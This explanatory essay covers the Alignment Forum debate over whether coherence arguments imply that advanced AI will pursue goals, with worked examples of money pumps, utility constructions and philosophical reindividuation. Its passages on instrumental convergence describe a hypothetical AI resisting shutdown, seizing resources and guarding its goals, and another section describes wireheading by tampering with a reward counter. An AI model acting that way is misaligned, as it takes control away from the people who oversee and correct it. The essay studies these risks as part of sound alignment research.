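# Do coherence arguments imply that advanced AI will have goals? The Alignment Forum debate of 2018–2021

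## What did coherence arguments say about advanced AI?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices violate certain consistency conditions will do worse by its own preferences than it could have. Economists and philosophers have long used such arguments to defend maximizing expected utility as a rule for deciding under uncertainty. From about 2007, a few people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence began using them to predict how it would behave. They reasoned that a machine far more capable than any human would presumably not keep throwing away things it values. If so, one can infer something about how it will choose before anybody has built it, whatever it is made of.

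People have long disputed how much coherence arguments imply about advanced AI. In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which argued that one cannot infer from them that a machine has goals. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, which was then little more than a month old. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, had built the forum, and Oliver Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, introduced it as a hub for technical research on AI alignment (roughly, how to get AI systems to do what people want of them). When the site was almost three years old, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments there, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. Much of the debate took place in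 those comments, and several people publicly revised their views as it went on.

Shah was responding to a line of thought that readers knew mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and broadly agreed with him. Katja Grace argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Alex Turner approached the question by proving theorems about when agents seek power. Yudkowsky did not respond directly to Shah's post until 2026.

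### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences, meaning which outcomes it favors over others. Often an agent cannot choose an outcome directly and has to choose a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer takes the available action with the highest expected utility.

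There is a small example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. Say that an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's only apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is

½ × 2 + ½ × (3 × 0.5) = 1 + 0.75 = 1.75,

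against 1 for keeping the apple, so the maximizer accepts. The numbers mean less than they seem to. Double them all, or add a million to the value of every final outcome, and every choice stays the same. Nor does the formula settle which things deserve a high number. An agent that values an orange at only 0.1 will turn the same bet down (its average is 0.8) and is maximizing expected utility just as well.

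Why this rule and not some other? The textbook answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the VNM theorem. It concerns agents whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never finds two options simply incomparable.
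- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third thing Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough. No outcome is so good or so terrible that it swamps all odds.

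Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem therefore gives a much more compact description of an agent that satisfies the axioms. It doesn't mention losing money or intelligence, so anyone who predicts that a future machine will satisfy the axioms needs a separate reason.

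### The money pump

The usual reason is a story about a trader. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and suppose each preference is strong enough that the agent would pay one cent to trade up. (The fruits come from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by Grace.)

The agent starts with an apple. A trader offers a quince in exchange for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers quinces to apples. The trader then offers a pear for the quince and a cent, and an apple for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts both trades and ends up with the apple it began with and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost the agent three dollars.

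No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple. The agent is also following a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and is better in at least one situation. Here the alternative is to refuse every trade and keep the apple and the three cents.

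The argument works only if the agent cares about the cents. AI Impacts supposes that money buys fruit and that the agent prefers any fruit to none, so each lost cent means a little less fruit. Yudkowsky adds that the cent can stand for time the agent wasted going in circles, which it could have spent on something else it wanted.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The money pump would be of little interest if it exposed only obvious blunders, such as a circle of three stated preferences. Yudkowsky's essay extends the idea to choices that do not look foolish individually. Near the start, he asks why an artificial intelligence would care which formalism is popular with academics. He answers by going through a series of cases and trying to show, without assuming the axioms, that a person whose choices do not fit the formalism is giving something up.

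In one of them, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples for nothing, however much she values oranges, because she didn't trade apples for oranges at a consistent rate.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more people with the same money. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, then (setting aside options too large for what is left of his budget) an observer can describe Robert as putting a consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky claims only that Robert's outward choices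 look *as if* he had such a price, and notes that Robert may never think of one and may be appalled by the idea.

The same kind of argument applies to probabilities. Someone who assigns a 60% chance to heads and a 70% chance to tails would trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they would value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They would then lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin landed. So the probabilities assigned to mutually exclusive outcomes should not add up to more than one.

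The hardest case is the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choice under risk. In Yudkowsky's adaptation, people choose between 1A and 1B, and then between 2A and 2B:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people take 1A and 2B. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function is consistent with both. Suppose the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of $1 million is *a*, and the utility of $5 million is *b*. Taking 1A requires *a* > 0.9*b*. Taking 2B requires 0.45*b* > 0.5*a*, which is the same as 0.9*b* > *a*.

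This pair of preferences violates independence, since 2A and 2B are just 1A and 1B preceded by a coin flip that leaves the player with nothing half the time. It also allows a money pump. Suppose a switch, initially set to A, determines which gamble the player gets if the coin lands tails, while heads pays nothing. Before the flip, the player prefers 2B to 2A and pays a cent to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. The player then faces 1A and 1B, prefers the certain million, and pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

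Yudkowsky does not pretend that these cases prove the general result. In a footnote he calls them intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he names a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, the complete class theorem, as the real argument for expected utility, one he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. What impresses him is that so many different arguments end at the same structure, and that no rival theory of choice has anything like that support. (None of his cases deals with completeness, and critics later objected that an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the pumps.)

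### Why a capable machine would look coherent

People often choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles and still get through life well enough. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that a machine would be different because of the process that makes an agent capable.

His example is an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it prefers each next city to the last. It has then spent $150 to end up where it started. Almost any pressure that improves the agent will tend to remove this habit. The agent may notice the waste and change itself, or its programmers may not want to pay for the taxis. A training process that rewards good results will reward the circular trip less than staying at home, and natural selection would work in the same direction. This can happen without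 anyone caring about rationality as such, as long as particular losses are recognized as losses and are easy to fix.

Yudkowsky argues that people should not expect to be able to name in advance any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent, and so should reason about it as if it were coherent. If an inconsistency is simple enough for a person to predict, it is also simple enough for the agent to find, and if it is harmful enough to matter, the agent has reason to fix it. He does not claim that the agent becomes perfectly coherent, which would take far too much computing. Even an advanced reasoner might give a theorem a low probability when asked about it alone, and a higher one when asked about the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma suggests the proof. Those answers are inconsistent, since two statements cannot be more probable together than either is alone.

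He lists several ways this could fail. The argument may not apply to some mind designs. There may be a better decision theory that nobody has found. An inconsistency could persist indefinitely if it never causes the agent any loss. Or developers might get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. Such a system might never go through the kind of optimization that the argument depends on. He also advises against any plan for safe AI that would fail catastrophically if the assumption of coherence were wrong.

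### The chain from coherence to risk

Readers joined these pieces into an argument that advanced AI is dangerous. Shah sketches it at the start of his post, and Grace reconstructs it in more detail. In short form it goes like this:

1. A superintelligent AI leaves no inconsistency in its choices that humans could notice and exploit.
2. So, to humans, it looks like an expected-utility maximizer.
3. So it pursues goals. (*This is the step in dispute.*)
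4. So it is dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong.

The support for the last step is older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favorite illustration in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, is a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off, because it could then play no chess. More computers and energy would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them, with no particular concern for whoever has them now. It will try to improve its own software, and it will protect its utility function from change, because a future version that cared about something else would play less chess.

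A robot that wanted to prove theorems or make paperclips, rather than play chess, would have much the same reasons to survive and gather resources. Writers on AI risk now call this instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. If the claim is true, giving an AI a harmless-sounding goal provides little protection. As Grace describes the danger, AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than humans at achieving them, so any mismatch between their goals and human ones is a serious risk.

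Omohundro also used coherence arguments. In the same talk, he described a money pump in which an agent drives in circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York. He argued that a self-improving AI would remove more of its own irrationality than markets or evolution would, because it could inspect its design for every weakness, while competitors punish only the weaknesses they have already found. But he began by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. As Shah points out, Omohundro starts from goals and derives expected-utility maximization and the drives from them. His argument therefore supports the move from 3 to 4 but not the move from 2 to 3.

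That move is easy to make without noticing, because a utility maximizer does whatever it expects will lead to outcomes its utility function ranks higher, which in ordinary speech already sounds like having a goal. The argument, as Grace reconstructs it without endorsing it, treats maximizing utility and being goal-directed as pretty much the same thing. But by "goal-directed" she specifically means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and the VNM axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. In the examples above, an outcome was a piece of fruit or a sum of money, but it could also be the entire course of events, including every movement the agent made along the way. Shah accepted the first two steps and rejected the third, arguing that when outcomes are that broad, any behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function.

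## Can any behavior be described as maximizing expected utility?

Shah proves that any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. For any rule for choosing actions, he shows how to write down a utility function that the rule maximizes.

He begins with a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it could face. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. Write *h* for a history and *a* for an action, and define

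U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of this utility over all time steps. An agent that follows the policy for ten steps gets 1 each time, for a total of 10. This is the maximum, because no step gives more than 1, and an agent that departs from the policy at any step gets 9 or less.

### A robot with two moves

For example, a robot might move twice, going left or right each time, and then stop. Its policy has to cover three histories: no move yet, a move left, or a move right. Suppose the policy is to go left first, and then to go right whatever the first move was. (The policy covers a first move to the right, even though a robot following it never makes one.) The recipe then assigns 1 to going left at the first step, 1 to going right at the second, and 0 to everything else.

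| First move | Second move | Utility at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Right | Left | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 + 1 | 1 |

Left-then-right has the highest utility, as the recipe guarantees. The robot has eight possible policies (two choices at each of three histories), and the recipe works for all of them.

The result is the same when chance is involved. Suppose that after the first move a lamp shows green or red, each with probability one half, and that the robot's policy is now to go left first, then left on green and right on red. A robot that follows this policy gets 2 whichever color comes up, so its expected utility is 2. A robot that ignores the lamp and goes left both times gets 2 on green and 1 on red, which averages 1.5. If the lamp were green 90% of the time, the second robot would average 1.9, which is still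 less than 2. Following the policy gives higher expected utility under any beliefs about the lamp that leave both colors possible.

Shah derives the utilities from the robot's behavior, without any information about what the robot wants, so the utility function can't predict anything that the policy doesn't already determine.

The recipe also works for the fruit trader, which paid three cents to end up with the apple it started with. AI Impacts makes the general point that an agent could have a utility function that rates whatever history it produces above all others. If the trader prefers making three pointless trades to keeping its apple and its money, then it got what it wanted and lost nothing it cared about in the money pump.

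### A correction from the comments

Shah linked to an earlier use of the construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it, and they use the construction to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends and avoids a list of known failures. If H is not empty, a trivial reward function suffices, one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An optimal agent then stays in H with probability 1. Leike and colleagues immediately add that this does not show that a model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly.

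The paper's condition depends on the whole history, whereas Shah's depends only on whether the current action is the prescribed one. One of the paper's authors pointed out in a comment on Shah's post that this matters when an action can end the episode. Suppose the policy's first action switches the robot off. A robot that obeys gets 1 in total. A robot that disobeys once, stays on, and then does what the policy prescribes for five steps gets 0 + 5 = 5. So the policy doesn't maximize Shah's utility function, and an agent that did would put off the prescribed action to keep collecting utility.

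The fix is to give the agent zero utility forever after its first deviation. The disobedient robot now gets 0 and the obedient one still gets 1. The only change in the table above is that going right twice falls from 1 to 0, because the second move no longer makes up for the first.

Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming episodes that never end, for which he thought either version works. That is roughly right, but it depends on how the endless rewards are added up. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) usually either discount later rewards or take the average. Under Shah's original definition, if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the policy earns 10 in total and an agent that lapses only at the first step earns 9. With averaging, a single lapse doesn't change the long-run average, so the two tie. Under the repaired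 version, the policy scores higher even with averaging, because the lapsing agent's average falls to 0.

Another reader raised a similar worry about one of Shah's examples, a robot that does nothing but twitch. The reader suggested that a robot maximizing its twitching should try not to break down, and might gather resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But his robot is a random number generator wired to motors. It computes no utilities and isn't trying to prolong anything. If it breaks down one day, the recipe assigns utility 1 to its breaking down at exactly that moment, because the utility function is an observer's description of what the robot did.

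### What the axioms still do

If any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility, the VNM theorem seems to have no content. Shah anticipated this objection, and his answer starts with a world without chance. Two of the four axioms, independence and continuity, are about gambles. An agent that knows exactly what each action will lead to never faces a gamble, so its behavior can't violate them. The other two axioms, completeness and transitivity, still apply, but the agent lives through only one history. Whatever history the agent chooses, an observer can afterwards rank it first and all the others tied below it, and that ranking is complete and transitive.

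The theorem is more useful when outcomes have probabilities. In a later comment, Shah described it as a way of writing down an agent's choices compactly. A list of what the agent would pick from every pair of N outcomes has N(N − 1)/2 entries, which is 45 for ten outcomes and 499,500 for a thousand. If the agent's choices are transitive and there are no ties, a ranking holds the same information in N entries.

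Preferences between lotteries can't be listed pair by pair, because probabilities vary continuously and even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries. The theorem shows that if the agent satisfies the axioms, N numbers are still enough to describe its preferences. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to a quince, 1 to a pear and 4 to an apple. A coin flip between an apple and a quince averages 2, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed pear. The same three numbers determine the agent's preferences between all other lotteries over these fruits.

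Under the theorem, each outcome can have any utility, regardless of the utilities of the others. People often reach stronger conclusions by adding the assumption that utility must rise with money, but the theorem doesn't supply that assumption. This is why Shah thinks the theorem adds almost nothing to the case for AI risk.

When the outcomes are whole histories, describing behavior with a utility function offers little compression. Shah's utility function needs an entry for each action after each history, so it is no shorter than the policy it came from. A robot with two possible moves can produce 4 complete histories in two steps and more than a million in twenty. The commenter who corrected Shah's construction thought it therefore overstated what anyone could build, since a policy with no pattern at all would be a look-up table larger than the physical universe. Shah agreed with the broader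 point but replied that the randomly twitching robot would still be possible.

The recipe also proves only that the policy an agent actually follows can be ranked highest. Matching a complete ranking of policies, including the ones the agent doesn't follow, is harder. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a mathematical study of when maximizing one reward function can reduce another, contains a small example. There are two states and two actions, and the action determines the next state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. There are four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, and always switch.

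There are 24 ways to rank these policies. If reward may depend only on the current state and action, only 12 of the rankings fit some reward function. For instance, no reward function ranks both staying put and switching above the two "always go to" policies. The discounted moves of the two "always go to" policies add up to one and a half times those of staying put plus half those of switching, so they can't both be worse than both of the others. Any one of the four policies can still be the best, by Shah's trick of giving a reward of 1 for each action it takes. If utility may depend on the whole history, all 24 rankings are possible again. A demand for consistency therefore rules something out only when what utility can depend on is limited and the observer knows more about the agent's preferences than which policy it chose.

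### Philosophers had met the problem before

After writing his post, Shah read James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), a philosophy paper on what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. He commented that it contained basically all the technical content of his post, in more depth. He liked Dreier's complaint that people misread decision theory as advice to maximize something. Dreier argues that an agent that obeys the axioms is already maximizing expected utility, while one that breaks them has no utility function whose expectation it could maximize. He concludes that the useful advice is to attend to the axioms.

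Dreier was writing about what decision theorists often do when sensible people seem to break an axiom. They describe the outcomes in more detail until the violation disappears. Philosophers call this fine individuation, or reindividuating the outcomes. Shah regards it as basically the same as moving from preferences over snapshots of the world to preferences over its entire history.

Describing outcomes in more detail is often reasonable. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utility function allows this preference, because the average of two numbers can't exceed both of them. But she cares about fairness, so her preference makes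 sense. To her, "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him".

The same textbook gives a version of the Allais paradox in which people prefer £1,000 for certain to a gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 19% chance of £1,200 to a 20% chance of £1,000. If the outcomes are only sums of money, these preferences conflict, as they did in Yudkowsky's version. But someone who wins nothing after having a 99% chance of at least £1,000 may also feel considerable frustration, and the textbook suggests including that in the description of the outcome.

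Adding a single outcome can remove the paradox, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let getting nothing be worth 0, £1,000 be worth 1, and £1,200 be worth 1.1. The 19% chance of £1,200 is then worth 0.209 and the alternative is worth 0.2, which fits the second choice. Without frustration, the risky gamble in the first choice is worth 0.8 + 0.209 = 1.009, which is more than the certain £1,000, so the numbers don't fit the preference for certainty. But if ending up with nothing *and* frustrated, which has a probability of 1%, is worth −1, the gamble is worth 0.999, less than the certain £1,000, and the numbers fit both choices.

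The trouble is knowing when to stop. The philosopher John Broome raised the question in the early 1990s with the case of Maurice, which Mamou (2018) retells in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. That is a circle. He explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay at home. So there are really two ways of staying at home, one cowardly and one not, and his ranking is:

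home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountains > home (having turned down the mountains).

The preferences no longer form a cycle. Broome saw that, without some restriction, this method can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes Herb's preferences transitive too.

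The same is true of the fruit trader, which prefers an apple (offered against a pear) to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple (offered against a quince). The money pump argument doesn't rule out this description, because it relies on treating the apple at the end as the same thing as the apple at the beginning. Filipović observes that money pumps can't settle how finely to describe outcomes unless one already assumes that outcomes should be described as goods people can exchange.

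Dreier reached Shah's conclusion about behavior 22 years before Shah did. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. These choices would reveal circular preferences only if each option stayed the same, but the Y she turned down and the Y she chose were offered at different times and alongside different alternatives. There is always some such difference, so no series of choices can prove that her preferences are intransitive.

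### Dreier's remedy

Dreier didn't want to give up on the axioms. He was attracted to a view of rationality, going back to David Hume, that lets people want anything as long as their preferences are consistent, and he thought this view relied heavily on decision theory. If the axioms don't rule out any preferences, then no preferences are irrational on this view.

Broome's own solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This works, but it requires deciding which preferences are rational, which a follower of Hume can't accept.

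So Dreier looked for a test that takes the person's own concerns as given. He distinguished practical preferences, between options a person could actually face, from non-practical ones, between options that could never be on offer together. Maurice can't choose between going to the mountains and staying at home having turned down Rome, because if the mountains are on offer, he turns them down by staying at home. But he can imagine that choice, so we can ask him whether he would prefer home to the mountains if staying at home weren't cowardly. His ranking implies that he would. If he says yes, he really was thinking of two kinds of staying at home, and his preferences are transitive; otherwise they aren't. Dreier counts him as irrational if he had never noticed the circle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

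This lets transitivity rule something out again, but perhaps not enough. Filipović argues that Herb can meet Dreier's requirement while his choices among actual shares remain as circular as before. Herb likes the option of Fiat when it is offered against Renault, so he can sincerely say that he'd prefer that option to Volkswagen, and he can have all the other hypothetical preferences that Dreier requires.

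Mamou objects that the test can also fail people who should pass. His Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the option that divides into two kinds, and nothing suggests that she would prefer any kind of staying at home to the mountains. Dreier could test every possible way of splitting the options, but then Mauricette would have to work through a long series of impossible choices before she counted as rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory presupposes a description containing everything the agent cares about, and that a separate theory is needed to determine which descriptions are legitimate. That seems right as an account of how people use the theory, but it doesn't resolve Herb's case, since he does care which share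 is the alternative.

Shah summarized Dreier's test as asking people whether they were individuating finely, and calling them inconsistent if they weren't. He warned that this summary was somewhat inaccurate, but took the test as a kind of admission that one can't detect inconsistency from behavior. Elsewhere in the discussion, he conceded that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous if one also knows what a system would do in counterfactual situations.

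With a person, we can learn about some of those situations by asking. Shah's original post had already considered a similar approach for an AI, defining its preferences as whatever it would choose between two histories if it had lots of time to think. He objected that the same definition applies to a thermostat or a rock. Someone who answers that a rock can't choose between histories needs an account of choice that applies to an AI but not to a rock.

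## What does the objection establish, and did anyone hold the view it refutes?

Showing that any behavior maximizes some utility function is not enough to separate utility from goals. Shah also needs there to be behavior that has no goal. Ronny Fernandez, one of the people who replied to him, set out the whole argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), roughly as follows:

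1. Any behavior maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behavior is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

Fernandez called the objection technically sound, but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. The form of the argument is valid. For example, every animal casts a shadow in sunlight, but not every animal can fly, so casting a shadow doesn't show that an animal can fly.

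The premises support the stronger conclusion that maximizing some utility function is no evidence that a system has goals. Suppose 30% of the systems people might build have goals. Because all the systems, with or without goals, maximize some utility function, learning that a particular one does so leaves the probability that it has goals at 30%.

Shah distinguished two reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals. Some people infer that they will from intelligence alone, while others think humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he argued only against the inference from intelligence. He left the question of what humans are likely to build to his next post.

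### Three agents without goals

Shah had no formal definition of "goal-directed" and admitted he was relying on fuzzy intuitions, so he argued for the second premise by example: the twitching robot, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. He said there was no particular way to exploit any of them.

This holds even for the agent that likes the letter "A". Suppose someone offers it the fruit trades from the money pump. If the options are called "accept" and "refuse", it will accept every trade until it runs out of money. If they are called "buy" and "abstain", it will abstain and keep all its money. An onlooker would say that the trader cheated the agent in the first case. But a money pump harms only an agent that cares about what it loses, and this agent never preferred having money to not having it, so it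 did no worse by its own preferences.

The random policy is a table that lists a randomly chosen action for every history. For the robot that moves twice, one could toss a coin for each of its three histories and write down the results. Shah's recipe works for this policy as for any other, but the table doesn't steer the robot toward anything. If there is a charger ten steps to the left, a random table has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the robot there in ten moves, and nothing in the table corrects the robot's course if somebody pushes it.

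One could reject the second premise by using "goal" so broadly that the robot's goal is to twitch as it does. That wouldn't rescue the argument for AI risk, because having a goal in this sense doesn't make a system dangerous. The twitching robot has no reason to resist being switched off, unlike Omohundro's chess player. Under the broad definition, step 3 (it pursues goals) follows, but step 4 (so it is dangerous) no longer does.

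### Could such an agent be intelligent?

None of the three agents seems intelligent, and people worry about superintelligent machines. Shah replied that the agents could be intelligent in principle. The twitching robot might contain machinery that predicts the future very accurately and works out how to bring about different outcomes, even though the results never affect what its motors do. That agent seems intelligent to Shah, and a critic who says it isn't has made goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah would then ask whether people need superintelligent AI at all, or could build something equally useful without the same risks.

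He fully agreed that nobody would build the robot with the idle predictor. But anyone who makes that objection relies on facts about humans, or about the processes that produce agents, and no longer on intelligence alone.

This is enough for a logical point, since a single possible exception defeats an entailment, but it is much less useful for forecasting. Building a predictor that never affects the agent's actions wastes money, and selection for useful behavior wouldn't favor keeping it. Shah's later examples are more realistic. In 2021 he said it was plausible that superintelligent expert systems (programs that apply large collections of explicit rules) wouldn't really care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, really cared about anything either.

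He also argued that being able to plan doesn't imply having goals. An AI might find plans for humans to carry out and, depending on how it found them, might never itself pursue resources or survival. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to acquire power. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that Google Maps works strictly within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and a sophisticated enough model will show that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy also doubted that it matters much who carries out the plan. People who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are in effect an extension of the AI, and if they do understand it, they could just as well let the AI carry it out.

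### Dangers that presuppose more than a utility function

Shah thought that the problems usually attributed to expected-utility maximization came from having goals, or from maximizing an explicit reward. Omohundro's drives are a clear example, because his definition of AI already includes goals.

One commenter doubted that goals were enough even there. Chess and Go programs were already superhuman in 2018 and seemed fully goal-directed, yet nobody had seen one shut down other programs to free computing power for a better game. Another commenter described how this could happen. A program that considers more moves uses more memory. If the computer runs out, the operating system may shut down other programs, which leaves more memory for the search and improves its play. Training could then reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game, even if the chess program had no representation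 of other programs. The first commenter replied that this depended on how the computer manages memory, and that a theorem about utility maximizers wouldn't have helped a programmer foresee it.

People also worry that a superintelligent AI will maximize a slightly wrong utility function. They often cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Shah first responded that this argument proves too much. If maximizing a slightly wrong utility function were always catastrophic, any behavior would be catastrophic, because any behavior maximizes some slightly wrong utility function.

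That response is a little hasty, since the function that fits a given behavior may be wildly wrong rather than slightly wrong. His other response is better. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to a thousand acceptable histories and, by mistake, to one in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, and assigns 0 to the rest. An agent that picks at random from the top-rated histories has a 1 in 1,001 chance of picking the mistaken one, and the harm would be minor. But the mistaken entry could have been a history in which everyone dies, so the example shows only that a small error need not be catastrophic.

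People worry about errors involving high-level concepts, such as whether humans care about their experiences reflecting reality. A utility function with such an error assigns the wrong value to a huge number of histories in the same way. Shah thinks only a very particular set of utility functions can be wrong like this, and that all of them lead to goal-directed behavior. He would therefore restate the worry as one about slightly wrong *goals*.

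Wireheading is when an AI tampers with the signal meant to measure its success. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each clean room in a ten-room house and can rewrite its counter to show 1,000. It should tamper if it judges the change by the new counter, since 1,000 beats 10, but it should clean the rooms if it judges by the old standard, since tampering cleans none. Shah credits the researcher Daniel Dewey with the point that these problems go away if the system evaluates a change by the standard it had before. So wireheading comes from maximizing reward by any means, which AI systems don't seem to have to do. Shah admitted that he didn't know how to build systems that reliably avoid the problem.

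He made an exception for an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes its expected value. He would expect such an AI to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be relatively simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behavior. "Checkmate the opponent" can be written in a few lines, whereas a function that favors one exact sequence of random twitches has to list the twitches. But applying this exception requires knowing how the AI works inside, and the coherence arguments were supposed to apply regardless of that.

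### What Shah did not claim

None of this shows that advanced AI will lack goals. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, and he said he worried about goal-directedness himself. He claimed that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than theorems, not that they are wrong.

He later gave a more intuitive reason why the argument for AI risk can't rest on the VNM theorem. If the argument works at all, it should also work in a universe without chance, where the AI can predict everything perfectly. But in that universe the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences, and it would be very strange if that implied a catastrophe.

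In 2021 Shah wrote that his argument on its own shouldn't strongly change anyone's probability that humans will build goal-directed systems. He thought someone who had reasoned "VNM theorem, therefore 99%" should become less confident, but he didn't expect that many people had reasoned that way. He also took the argument to suggest that people could try to avoid the problems above by building AI systems that are neither goal-directed nor explicit reward maximizers.

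### Did Yudkowsky make the mistake?

At the end of 2019, LessWrong users nominated and reviewed the best posts of 2018 before a vote. One user had found Shah's post very surprising and asked for a review by someone who broadly held the position it criticized.

Daniel Filan, Shah's colleague at Berkeley, came close to that description. He counted himself in the camp "freaking out about goal-directedness", but he judged that the post's main argument was true and that Shah had proved it. He thought the argument was important because it limits which arguments for worrying about goals are valid, and he hoped including the post in the "Best of 2018" collection would provoke his own camp into producing better arguments. He also listed five questions the post left open and guessed at the answers, and Shah then gave his own.

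| Question | Filan | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| What arguments would imply goal-directed behavior? | Doesn't know | Arguments about what humans will build; otherwise doesn't know |
| How likely is a random utility maximizer to be goal-directed? | Low | Depends on the distribution, but can be astronomically low |
| How often is it useful to model a system as maximizing utility in resources? | Frequently, if it is intelligent | Probably for some, perhaps many, powerful systems that humans build |
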